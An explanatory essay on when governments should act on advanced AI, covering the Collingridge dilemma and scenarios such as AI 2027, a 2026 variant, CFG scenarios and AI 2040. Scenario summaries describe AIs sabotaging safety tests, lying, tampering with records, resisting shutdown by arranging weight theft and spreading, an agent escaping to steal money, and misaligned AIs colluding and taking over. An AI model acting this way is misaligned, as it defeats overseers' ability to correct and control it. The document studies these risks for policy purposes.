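# The Timing of Government Action on Advanced AI: How Acting Early or Late Changes the Range of Outcomes

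## What does it mean for a government to act early or late on AI?

Governments may eventually want to slow, steer or stop the development of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. What they can achieve depends partly on when they start. Suppose, for example, that a law requires every company to let inspectors monitor its large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models from data.

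If the law takes effect while only a few firms can train a dangerous model, inspectors have a short list of places to visit. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, which are specialised computing chips, and few buildings hold that many. If the same law takes effect after one firm has trained such a model and somebody has copied it, inspectors can still watch the big sites, but they will learn nothing there about the copies. A finished model runs on a handful of GPUs. Its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, come to about a terabyte for the top openly available models, which fits on a portable drive. Deleting the model does not restore the earlier situation either. Ordinary training leaves copies and saved versions on many separate chips, and Barnett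 counts verifiable deletion among the unsolved problems, so a firm that had wiped everything might be unable to prove it to a rival government.

A government acts early on a measure if it acts while the measure can still work without imposing an intolerable burden, and late if it acts after that. The same year can be early for one measure and late for another.

### Three clocks

Whether a government is acting early on AI depends on the date, how capable AI has become, and how much of what has already happened can still be reversed.

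Lead time is the delay between deciding to create a law, an agency or a technical system and having one that works. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission's enforcement powers begin. The Commission announced plans to revise the Act before that date.

AI capabilities advance at an uneven pace. The main reason to expect the pace to change is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces their own successors. Some of this work is already automated. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites engineers at some leading labs who report that current AI systems write a significant majority of the code behind the next ones. If AI systems took over the rest, each generation might help build a better one faster. Takeoff is the period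 in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts, and superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. A law that takes two years to put in place would be ready well before the end of a ten-year takeoff, but it would come long after the end of a six-month one, even if the legislature began work on the first day.

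Even a rule that a legislature wrote in good time can become outdated as AI capabilities rise. Many proposals would regulate or ban training runs that exceed a compute threshold, a limit on total training computation. An inspector can apply such a limit before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. But algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods, keeps lowering the computation needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold protects less over time. If a dangerous capability needs an amount of computation C today, and methods improve by a factor g each year, then after t years it needs only C/gᵗ. The estimates that Barnett collects for g run from 3 to 60, and an official who sets a threshold today does not know the true rate. If the threshold is a tenth of what a dangerous model now needs, that safety margin lasts about twenty-five months at the slow rate and less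 than seven at the fast rate.

A development is reversible if someone can still undo it. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' "option to restrain", meaning their remaining ability to impose sufficient limits on AI development if they come to want them. He grades each as reversible (such as the political influence of AI companies), difficult to reverse, or almost impossible to reverse (such as the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model). These grades are one author's judgement, though the reasoning behind the extreme cases is easy to follow. A point of no return is the moment after which an option is permanently lost, whether or not anyone notices. Barnett thinks people probably would not notice, because nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do once it is trained.

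A government can act early by the calendar but too late to prevent an irreversible loss. For example, a state might pass a monitoring law several years before anyone builds superintelligence, but a few months after thieves have taken the weights of a model that can automate AI research. Conversely, a government can act at the last minute, with an alarming model already in use, and still be in time because the developer holds the only copy.

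### Attention, preparation and restriction

People who call for governments to "act on AI" may mean attention, preparation or restriction. Attention means taking advanced AI seriously, which may involve only regular briefings and some of a minister's time. Preparation means building the capacity to govern AI by hiring experts, finding out where the chips are, and drafting legal powers. It can include a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that brings a rule or power into force when met. Restriction means limiting what developers may do.

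A government can be early with one of these and late with the others. It may pay close attention for years but prepare nothing, or pay little attention until a warning shot (a harmful or alarming AI event short of catastrophe) and then restrict AI in a hurry. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is about how a crisis could lead to global coordination that looks nearly impossible today.

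A small example comes from the United States. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies and the government to work together on the release of frontier models, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much tougher measure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the department used export-control law to order the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The concern was that users could get past the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted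 partners".

The order came very quickly in calendar time, but late relative to the models' capability, since customers were already using them. There was still time to undo the deployment, because Anthropic ran the models itself and could withdraw them. The restriction also came before adequate preparation. With a tested way to check who was using the models, the same order would have disrupted far fewer people.

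The measures open to governments vary in severity. Transparency rules are the mildest. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish their policies for addressing catastrophic risks. Testing goes further, since it lets outsiders examine a model, perhaps before its release. Licensing forbids a company to develop or release a system without approval. In the strictest version, which Winter and Bullock compare to the American system for approving medicines, the company must first prove the system safe. A pause stops some or all frontier training for a time. The most severe measure is an international agreement to halt dangerous development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. This is the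 usual order, but it is rough, since a treaty that only obliged states to exchange information would restrict developers less than a domestic licence.

Other countries matter more towards the top of that list. A country that slows down alone uses up its lead, which is how many months it is ahead of its closest rival. Any lasting restraint therefore requires verification, the means by which states check that rivals keep to an agreement on AI. This would include monitoring devices on chips, inspectors in data centres and records of where new chips go.

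### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The problem of when to control a technology predates modern AI, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his summary that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

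*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but change is hard because many other technologies have grown up around the car, and because firms and users want it to continue.

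Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised keeping options open and making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people discover mistakes quickly and the mistakes do little harm. Croy reasonably objects that flexibility costs money, and that anyone too ignorant to foresee the harm is also too ignorant to judge how much flexibility is worth buying. But he argues that ignorance is never that complete. Knowledge comes by degrees, and someone planning for electric cars in 1990 could predict far more than anyone could about petrol cars in 1908.

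The historical record is more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and examines both in real cases. With nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge of the worst accidents was poor, but control was strong because there were a limited number of facilities, the operators were competent, and people widely agreed that the danger was real. The article places AI in a harder group, among technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that rules tend to miss their target. The monitoring law suggests that AI may belong in both groups at different times. As long as dangerous training needs enormous clusters of chips, regulators have a small number of sites to oversee, much as they do with nuclear power stations. Once copies of a model circulate, regulating it becomes more like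 regulating firearms.

AI may also strain Collingridge's scheme because a government may have no way to recall a model's weights once they are released. Collingridge allowed that control is sometimes impossible, but in his typical late case it is slow and expensive but possible, as with removing lead from petrol. Shen adds, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, that governments make the dilemma worse because each writes its AI rules with strategic advantage in mind, so they learn less from one another.

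The pacing problem is the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law. It differs from Collingridge's problem, though writers often mention the two together. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, names two results of the gap, which are that some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight at all. Winter and Bullock give an American example of an outdated rule, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, keeps the two problems separate. Either can occur without the other. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would still face Collingridge's problem of not knowing which laws to pass, and one with perfect foresight but a four-year legislative process would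 still face the pacing problem.

### Why timing changes the range of outcomes

When a government waits to act on AI, the delay may have a larger effect on which results remain possible than on how good the result is on average, which may get gradually worse the longer it waits.

Keeping the option to restrain advanced AI can make the worst case much less bad while barely changing the average outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 per cent chance that advanced AI turns out to need firm restraint. If it does not, society gains 50 units of value. If it does, a government that has kept the option can limit the loss to 10 units, while one that has let it lapse loses 100. Keeping the option reduces the value by 1 unit in either case. The prepared government therefore ends up with 49 or −11, and the unprepared one with 50 or −100. The average is 48.4 with the option and 48.5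 without it, but the worst case is about nine times as bad without it. If the chance of needing restraint is 10 per cent, the averages also differ substantially, at 43 with the option and 35 without it.

Acting too early can also narrow the range of outcomes, because a restriction may rule out good ones, such as medical advances that a banned line of research would have produced. Responding to Collingridge, who called time a "powerful closer of options," Croy argues that every decision closes some options and opens others, so what matters is whether the valuable ones survive. Much then depends on how easily each kind of mistake can be corrected. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser point out that governments can amend a bad rule, though they admit that rules tend to persist in practice. Once a model has been copied, a legislature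 cannot undo the copying by changing the law.

People who accept most of this still disagree about what governments should do. Some, like Scher and colleagues, want governments to prohibit the most dangerous AI development now, by international agreement. Others, including Winter and Bullock, want governments to prepare now and restrict development later if that becomes clearly necessary. A third camp would wait for stronger evidence before adding new rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) sets out their concern that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experimentation.

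## What happens in scenarios where governments act late?

No government has yet tried to restrain an AI system more capable than its own experts, so much of the debate over timing draws on scenarios, which are detailed stories about how AI might develop. The lessons readers can draw from a scenario about timing depend on how its writers treat the government.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds in 2030, from one where AI progress has slowed to one where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. None includes any intervention by the British government, so that civil servants can test a policy against each world and see what it would change. Other governments do act in the background, for example by agreeing on international standards. *AI Scenarios 2030* warns that AI could cause serious, perhaps existential, harm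 without government intervention. But because the scenarios leave out British intervention, they can't show when it would have come too late.

Other scenarios assume what governments do. The five in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), started from nine yes-or-no conditions. One is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on AI development. Another is whether the United States and China both launch huge state-backed AI projects. CFG discarded any of the 512 possible combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. This method can show what a treaty would have to cope with, but not whether governments would sign one.

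Another approach is to split the story at a government decision. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story up to one committee vote, then continues it twice, once for each result. Of the three approaches, this one is the most relevant to governments acting late.

### What the government knows in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

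In January 2027 about 50 government officials know what OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, can do. In February the company briefs the National Security Council and the Defense Department. Officials are most interested in the model's hacking skills, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer drafts a memo of options ranging from business as usual to nationalising the company. The President's advisers, who include tech industry leaders, talk him out of major action, and he only adds security requirements to a defence contract. Chinese spies then steal Agent-2.

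In May the President and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent, but not on what that implies. America's allies know much less. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British never see the models used only in-house. In July rival American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but by then the President firmly supports the company. In August officials make plans to hand the rivals' data centres to OpenBrain and to bomb China's, while a much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes control. Diplomats sketch an arms-control treaty, but Chinese overtures produce no agreement.

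So the government pays attention fairly early. It also prepares, mostly to win a race with China. It does nothing to slow OpenBrain's research.

Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is a better AI researcher than any human, and with 300,000 copies OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If officials deliberate for a month, about four years' worth of ordinary progress happens in the meantime. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. For instance, it does better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been deliberately sabotaging them. The researchers write a memo urging the company to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the company's leaders hesitate.

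In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a frightened White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4.

### The two endings

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains the model until the warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In November a frightened China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, but the President refuses because America is winning. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027, about two months after the vote, was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own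 future. Nobody notices when that chance passes, because the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier. In mid-2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It first cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, which is enough evidence for the company to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead by switching.

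The President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry, to protect OpenBrain. He effectively closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. By January 2028 OpenBrain has a model that is readable and aligned. It reaches superintelligence in April.

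The late intervention therefore delays development by a few months but never stops it. The United States and China agree to a treaty in July 2028, but their AIs negotiate it, and the Chinese AI secretly betrays China. People survive and prosper. However, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AIs, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could plausibly either give up this power or keep it indefinitely.

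### What the late rescue relies on

Two votes out of ten determine which ending happens. Even when those votes go to the slowdown, it works only because many other things also go well.

Late action succeeds in this scenario only if five things happen. First, the researchers have to catch Agent-4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that the researchers would fail, since the model is already somewhat superhuman at the relevant work. Second, somebody has to leak the memo. Third, Agent-4, which runs much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, has to stay in its data centre while people take away its privileges. Fourth, the heads of the rival companies have to give up their projects without going to court. Fifth, researchers have to work out how to align a model more capable than themselves in about three months, though the field has no settled method and AIs must do most of the work.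 If each of these had a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened (an invented figure), all five would happen only about 17 per cent of the time.

The writers describe the slowdown scenario as their best guess at how people might muddle through with luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They say it makes optimistic technical assumptions and is a forecast, not a plan anyone should aim for. They still think voting to slow down was the better choice.

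The group also tried to write an ending closer to what it would recommend, in which both countries stop after strong evidence of misalignment and sign a treaty negotiated by people rather than AIs, but found it hard to make this realistic. Acting late may partly explain the difficulty, because the ending had to start from the same crisis, with the two countries two months apart in AI development and no tested way to check on each other. In the group's later scenario, AI 2040, governments act in time.

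### If the AI resists a shutdown

Agent-4's passivity is the most questionable of the five conditions. A variant that the AI Futures Project helped develop in early 2026 drops it. The variant also gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, makes alignment slightly easier and has the US government respond more competently.

In this scenario, an AI removes a safety check from hospital software in mid-2027, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. Congress responds by passing a law that requires companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for testing, and it funds research on controlling AI. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks on 10 October, the President orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to examine each other. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but officials conclude that it is more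 likely than not to be misaligned. The President has OpenBrain terminate every copy it is running. In the original slowdown scenario, OpenBrain kept using Agent-4 under restrictions until it had much stronger proof.

The order still comes too late, because Agent-4 made contingency plans in September and let Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights in early October. It then spreads from China to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. On 5 November it publishes its weights on the open internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, more than a dozen of which begin to use it. After an attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war, the United States accepts a settlement. Humanity keeps the Earth, but the misaligned AIs receive three quarters of space's resources. To enforce the truce, states must at first switch off roughly 90 per cent of the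 world's AI computing power.

A shutdown order works only on copies controlled by someone who will obey it. In the original story, the committee has time to deliberate because every copy of Agent-4 is in OpenBrain's data centres. In the variant, the theft ends the chance of a clean shutdown days before the public learns of the problem from the leak. By then, even the most competent White House could not have restored that chance. An effective shutdown would have required either stronger security or a trigger for stopping a model at the first serious signs of misalignment.

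Competence improves what happens next. Elara-3 gives the United States a trustworthy model to fall back on, and the emergency inspections work only because people had already invested in the necessary technology. The variant cannot isolate the effect of resistance, though, because it also changes several other assumptions.

### Missed chances in the CFG scenarios

*AI 2027* and its variant both assume very fast progress and a single crisis. CFG covers a wider range, with five scenarios that each have two endings, and the harm from acting late varies considerably between scenarios.

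Acting late does the least harm in "Plateau", where AI runs into technical limits. In one ending, change is slow enough for society to adapt, and governments lose little by having waited. In the other, a company makes a breakthrough in 2027 that policymakers treat as an isolated success. Four months later, a competitor publishes the weights of a comparable model, with safeguards meant to resist tampering. Governments could have acted before this release, but many, especially in Europe, depend on free models for public services and see no reason to restrict them. In December, a research collective removes the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The United States, the EU and China then ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The ban cannot recall existing copies, so countries have to rely on defences, including an EU cyber police force and security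 software that small businesses resent having to buy.

In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate and Europe has too little bargaining power. Its chance to gain more comes in 2025 and 2026, when member states are arguing over where to build large computing centres. In the better ending, a European company trains a competitive model, so Brussels can resist American lobbying, and only one of the five big American firms leaves. In the worse ending, the Commission responds to American pressure with surprise audits and larger fines, the firms begin to pause their European operations, and the EU scrambles to keep essential digital services going. Europe has plenty of law in both endings, but in the worse one it has no good substitute for the American firms and cannot create one during the dispute.

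"Diplomacy" is the scenario most favourable to late action. In 2026 a company publishes research showing that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. Experts are alarmed, but policymakers take little notice. In late 2027 a widely used AI agent called Nova does escape, and its copies steal about $140,000 before the authorities shut them down. The incident is frightening but does little damage, and governments quickly agree to fund safety research together. In 2029 a leading company calls for a ban that would cover even models used in-house, but the technology to verify such a ban is not ready. Washington and Beijing settle for a ban on releasing more capable models to the public, because they can verify that.

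Both endings start from that compromise. In one, researchers learn to detect deception in AI models, and a licensing treaty follows in 2031. In the other, new models become harder to understand, the release ban prevents outside researchers from studying them, and in 2031 the two countries start to loosen their restrictions to compete. The late agreement gives researchers more time in both endings, but it helps only if they use that time well.

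Verification matters even more in "Arms race". The United States and China start secret military AI projects in 2026. In July 2028 China, which is losing, proposes a pause and links it to its plans for Taiwan. The Americans refuse because they could not check that China was complying. In one ending, war breaks out a month later. In the other, a nuclear standoff forces a truce that neither side knows how to enforce. Neutral countries station auditors at data centres and chip factories, while governments restrict commercial AI so heavily that markets crash. A reliable system of tamper-proof chips is still two years away. For a less damaging truce, governments would have had to start work on such a system well before 2028.

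"Take-off" leaves governments with the least influence. In 2027 the leading company stops releasing its best models, so the public can no longer see how far AI has advanced. A safety-minded competitor urges the government to slow development, but officials ignore it. In 2029 terrorists use a freely available model to make a virus, and the authorities only just contain the outbreak. Governments respond with better disease monitoring, faster vaccine production and tighter control of laboratories. These measures are useful, but they don't give anyone control over the AIs, which by 2030 are running whole organisations while people approve their recommendations. The scenario ends in either abundance or an AI takeover, depending on what goals the AIs turn out to have, which no government can influence by that stage.

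### How much these stories can prove

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 can seem likely to a reader, although each added detail makes the whole story less likely. This applies equally to its race and slowdown endings. Neither the Government Office for Science nor CFG assigns likelihoods to its scenarios, and counting CFG's good and bad endings would be a poor way to estimate them. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) circulate without large-scale misuse because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it did not consider those futures unlikely.

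The branch point in *AI 2027* is also a choice. The race ending was written first because it seemed most plausible to the authors, who then returned to the committee vote to find a more hopeful path. *AI 2027* could have split the story in February 2027, when the President reads his memo of options, or in August, when China is interested in a treaty. A February split would have made the theft of Agent-2 the central problem. The October split makes a last-minute vote look decisive, although much of what the committee can achieve depends on decisions that others made months earlier.

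Agreement between the scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers influenced one another. CFG consulted two of *AI 2027*'s writers and used the project's estimates of computing power. In both projects, misaligned AIs from different developers secretly agree to build a common successor, and the 2026 variant also borrows this plot point. Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, but they ran these themselves.

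The scenarios are more useful as sets of conditional claims, which a reader can check one at a time, than as forecasts. Some of these claims hold however likely the full scenario is. For example, if a regulator's powers begin only when a model is released, a company can hide a model it uses only in-house. Two rivals also cannot agree to a verifiable pause until they have a way to verify it.

The dates in *AI 2027* have been only partly tested, because its main events are still to come as of early December 2026. It puts the theft in February 2027, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March and the vote in October. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and their coding forecasts have held up well. They expected the AI of early 2026 to be like a scatterbrained employee, quick at well-defined programming but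 bad at long tasks. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the evaluator METR showing that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time, compared with about 4 minutes in March 2024.

The scenario's picture of the industry has been less accurate. It put one company three to nine months ahead of the rest, but several American companies were close together at the start of 2026. The real US government also intervened sooner, issuing its order to Anthropic in June 2026, sixteen months before the fictional committee's vote. However, a government may find it harder to notice and stop a model that its developer uses only for research than one sold to the public.

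Superhuman AI may well arrive later than in the story. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it, 2027 was their single most likely year, not their median forecast. A later date would leave the argument about lateness mostly intact, because that argument depends on how fast AI improves once it automates research. They think this stage could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than they depict. In the story, the government has eight months between the February briefing and the October vote. It would have more than three years if progress were five times slower, and about seven weeks if it were five times faster.

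## What happens in scenarios where governments act in time?

The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, released the most detailed scenario of timely action, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* is subtitled "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

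Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, acknowledges that the US government makes only good choices in the Plan A scenario, while other countries pursue their own interests and thwart the US when they have a reason to. The scenario therefore provides little evidence about whether a government would act in time. It is more useful for understanding what a willing government would have to do, in what order, and how long it could take.

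### The choice in 2029

In 2027 and 2028 the AIs improve, but people still have to manage them, and no company has fully automated even its programming. AI begins to have noticeable effects on jobs, and by the 2028 election it is the issue voters talk about most. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, says in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that real progress will probably be a bit faster than this. In the scenario, the new president then has five broad options.

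| Plan | What the United States does | How far it can slow down |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races China at full speed and lets AIs take over AI research | Not at all |
| C | Races China, with modest safeguards | A few months, or China overtakes it |
| B | Adds safeguards and sabotages Chinese AI projects | Somewhat longer, if the sabotage works |
| A | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly under mutual inspection | About ten years |
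| S | Agrees with China to shut down frontier development | For as long as the agreement lasts |

The two governments may still negotiate under Plans B, C and D. In the project's short scenarios for each plan, the talks fail because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, graded similar scenarios from A to D in 2025. His grades depend on who is willing to give up speed for safety. A strong international agreement might allow ten years of safety work. If only the US government is committed, there might be one to three years. If only the leading company is committed, it can use its lead of some months over competitors for safety work. In the worst case, the company is mostly indifferent too, and at most a few dozen employees work on safety with whatever resources they get. Greenblatt expected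 the risk of an AI takeover to rise with each grade from A to D.

### How the agreement works

The president chooses Plan A in 2029. China accepts because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the scenario, describes the first deal as a crude stopgap that the two countries rush to make and improve later.

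The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, describes a stopgap in which large-scale AI research shuts down for about six months in 2029. A full stop is easier to check than a slowdown because inspectors can enforce it by visiting sites and comparing them with each country's declarations, without access to the other side's software. To enforce a slowdown, they have to know what the computers are doing.

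The countries next take control of the chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them. The two governments therefore order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors. Finding the chips already in use is slightly harder. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records help locate many of the rest. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They move these chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors can check the monitoring equipment.

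That equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to an estimate in 80,000 Hours, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Lead time is therefore a much bigger obstacle than money. If nobody develops the devices before the agreement, the countries have to rely on the shutdown or on each other's word until the devices are ready.

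The agreement separates data centres that train new models from those that only run approved models for customers. Customers keep their privacy, but the training centres are almost completely open. Anyone can read the code, follow the experiments or rent computing power to run their own. The finished weights stay inside. To protect them, the transparency plan limits outgoing data to about a megabyte per second and publishes a copy of everything that leaves. The limit alone is weak protection, because a one-terabyte model, the size of today's top open ones, could be copied out in under twelve days. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, but that would require far larger models or a far lower data limit. At today's model sizes, protection would depend mostly on the public record of outgoing data.

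### The ceiling, the pause and the handover

In the early 2030s the two countries speed up again, under a shared ceiling on how capable an AI may be. They raise the ceiling together, and companies in many countries sell models that come close to it. The governments try to get most of the improvement from additional chips and little from better methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that inspectors can count chips, but an open research system can't keep its methods from a secret project.

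Extra computing power also lets companies accept a loss of efficiency in return for a safer design, which the author calls a safety tax. For example, an AI that reasons in readable text is easier to monitor than one that reasons in strings of internal numbers. If the unreadable design is more efficient, a company in a race has to adopt it. Under the agreement, both countries can ban that design and use more chips to reach the same level of capability.

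In the mid-2030s, governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities, at roughly the level of the best human experts. Kokotajlo thinks AIs at that level would be weak enough to control with fairly ordinary techniques but strong enough to transform the economy. The AIs work in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Teams of attackers continuously test the defences. The safety of this stage doesn't depend on the AIs being aligned, although the people overseeing them hope that they mostly are.

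The AIs' most important job is alignment research. In *AI 2027*'s late rescue, researchers have about three months for this. Kokotajlo considers a few months far too short, because a misaligned AI may hide its faults and researchers may have to abandon a design and start again several times. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people.

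In this scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036, and most people live on a citizens' dividend. The world economy grows so fast that governments agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi calls this forecast overly optimistic but says slower growth would not change the central recommendations.

Around 2040, once the countries are very confident that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over a few matters, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human governments still make policy. The scenario places superintelligence soon afterwards, mainly to keep the story moving. Astral Codex Ten argues that if the AIs wanted to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them, because the dangers of delay would by then be much smaller.

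### How early is early enough?

The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AIs can do all of an AI company's programming. *Additional research for Plan A*, by another of the scenario's authors, says things look very good with this start and would look even better with an earlier one. After that point, secret projects become much more worrying, presumably because a small stock of hidden chips can achieve more when it runs better AIs.

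The same author sees a reason to expect a late start. Political will for drastic measures grows as AI's effects on the world grow, so an agreement becomes easier to reach as it becomes less useful. The author would therefore propose the plan to the current administration and to every later one.

2029 may be too late by Kokotajlo's own forecast, which puts the median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. Domestic rules would already be slowing research if a company made a breakthrough during the negotiations. China would also have more reason to believe a government that had made real sacrifices. The drawback is that China would catch up a little, but Kokotajlo expects this effect to be small because much Chinese progress builds on American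 progress.

Governments can also slow AI development too early. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes a hypothetical long pause for safety research before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers would have had to throw away most of their results. Such a pause can leave the world worse off because it uses up political support and the leading country's advantage. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, development is also faster and more dangerous when it resumes.

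The author therefore cares more about what people do during a slowdown than about how long it lasts. The author estimates that a well-run ten-year version of Plan A would have a 95 per cent chance of leading to a great future. The estimate is 50 per cent for a ten-year slowdown that simply capped computing power, with no exception for safety research, and 20 per cent for no slowdown at all. These are one person's guesses about events without precedent. Comparing the first two is still useful because both slowdowns last ten years, and the author attributes the difference of 45 percentage points to how well governments run them. To tell safety research from other research, a government needs expert staff and access to the data centres, which takes preparation.

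### Why a slowdown can't last too long

The scenario's writers do not think the slowest plan is the safest, for three reasons that Astral Codex Ten sets out.

International agreements weaken over time. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One of the scenario's authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, an agreement would have a 25 per cent chance of lasting twenty years in good condition and about a 3 per cent chance of lasting fifty.

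Even if inspectors find 98.5 per cent of the chips, a cheating government might use the other 1.5 per cent to train a military AI. The project calculates that this would take somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A competent secret effort in China would probably have fewer chips, with a median estimate of about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. However, it would benefit from the open research system, because about 67 per cent of improvements in methods would leak, according to a rough guess in the transparency plan. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the official ones, or is on course to, at around 20 per cent.

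Training methods also become more efficient, and chips get cheaper. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, a treaty that tracks large data centres no longer protects anyone. Governments could slow this trend without much sacrifice, but stopping it might require authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown.

All three reasons point to a limit of one or two decades. Astral Codex Ten adds a fourth, which the main scenario leaves out. Safe AI could help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so these risks accumulate while the world waits for it. This reason would also set a limit of decades, though probably a later one.

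Plan A allows the pause to continue past its 2040 limit if researchers haven't solved alignment by then. But it argues that each extra year has drawbacks, so the countries should use the time they have and not plan on getting more.

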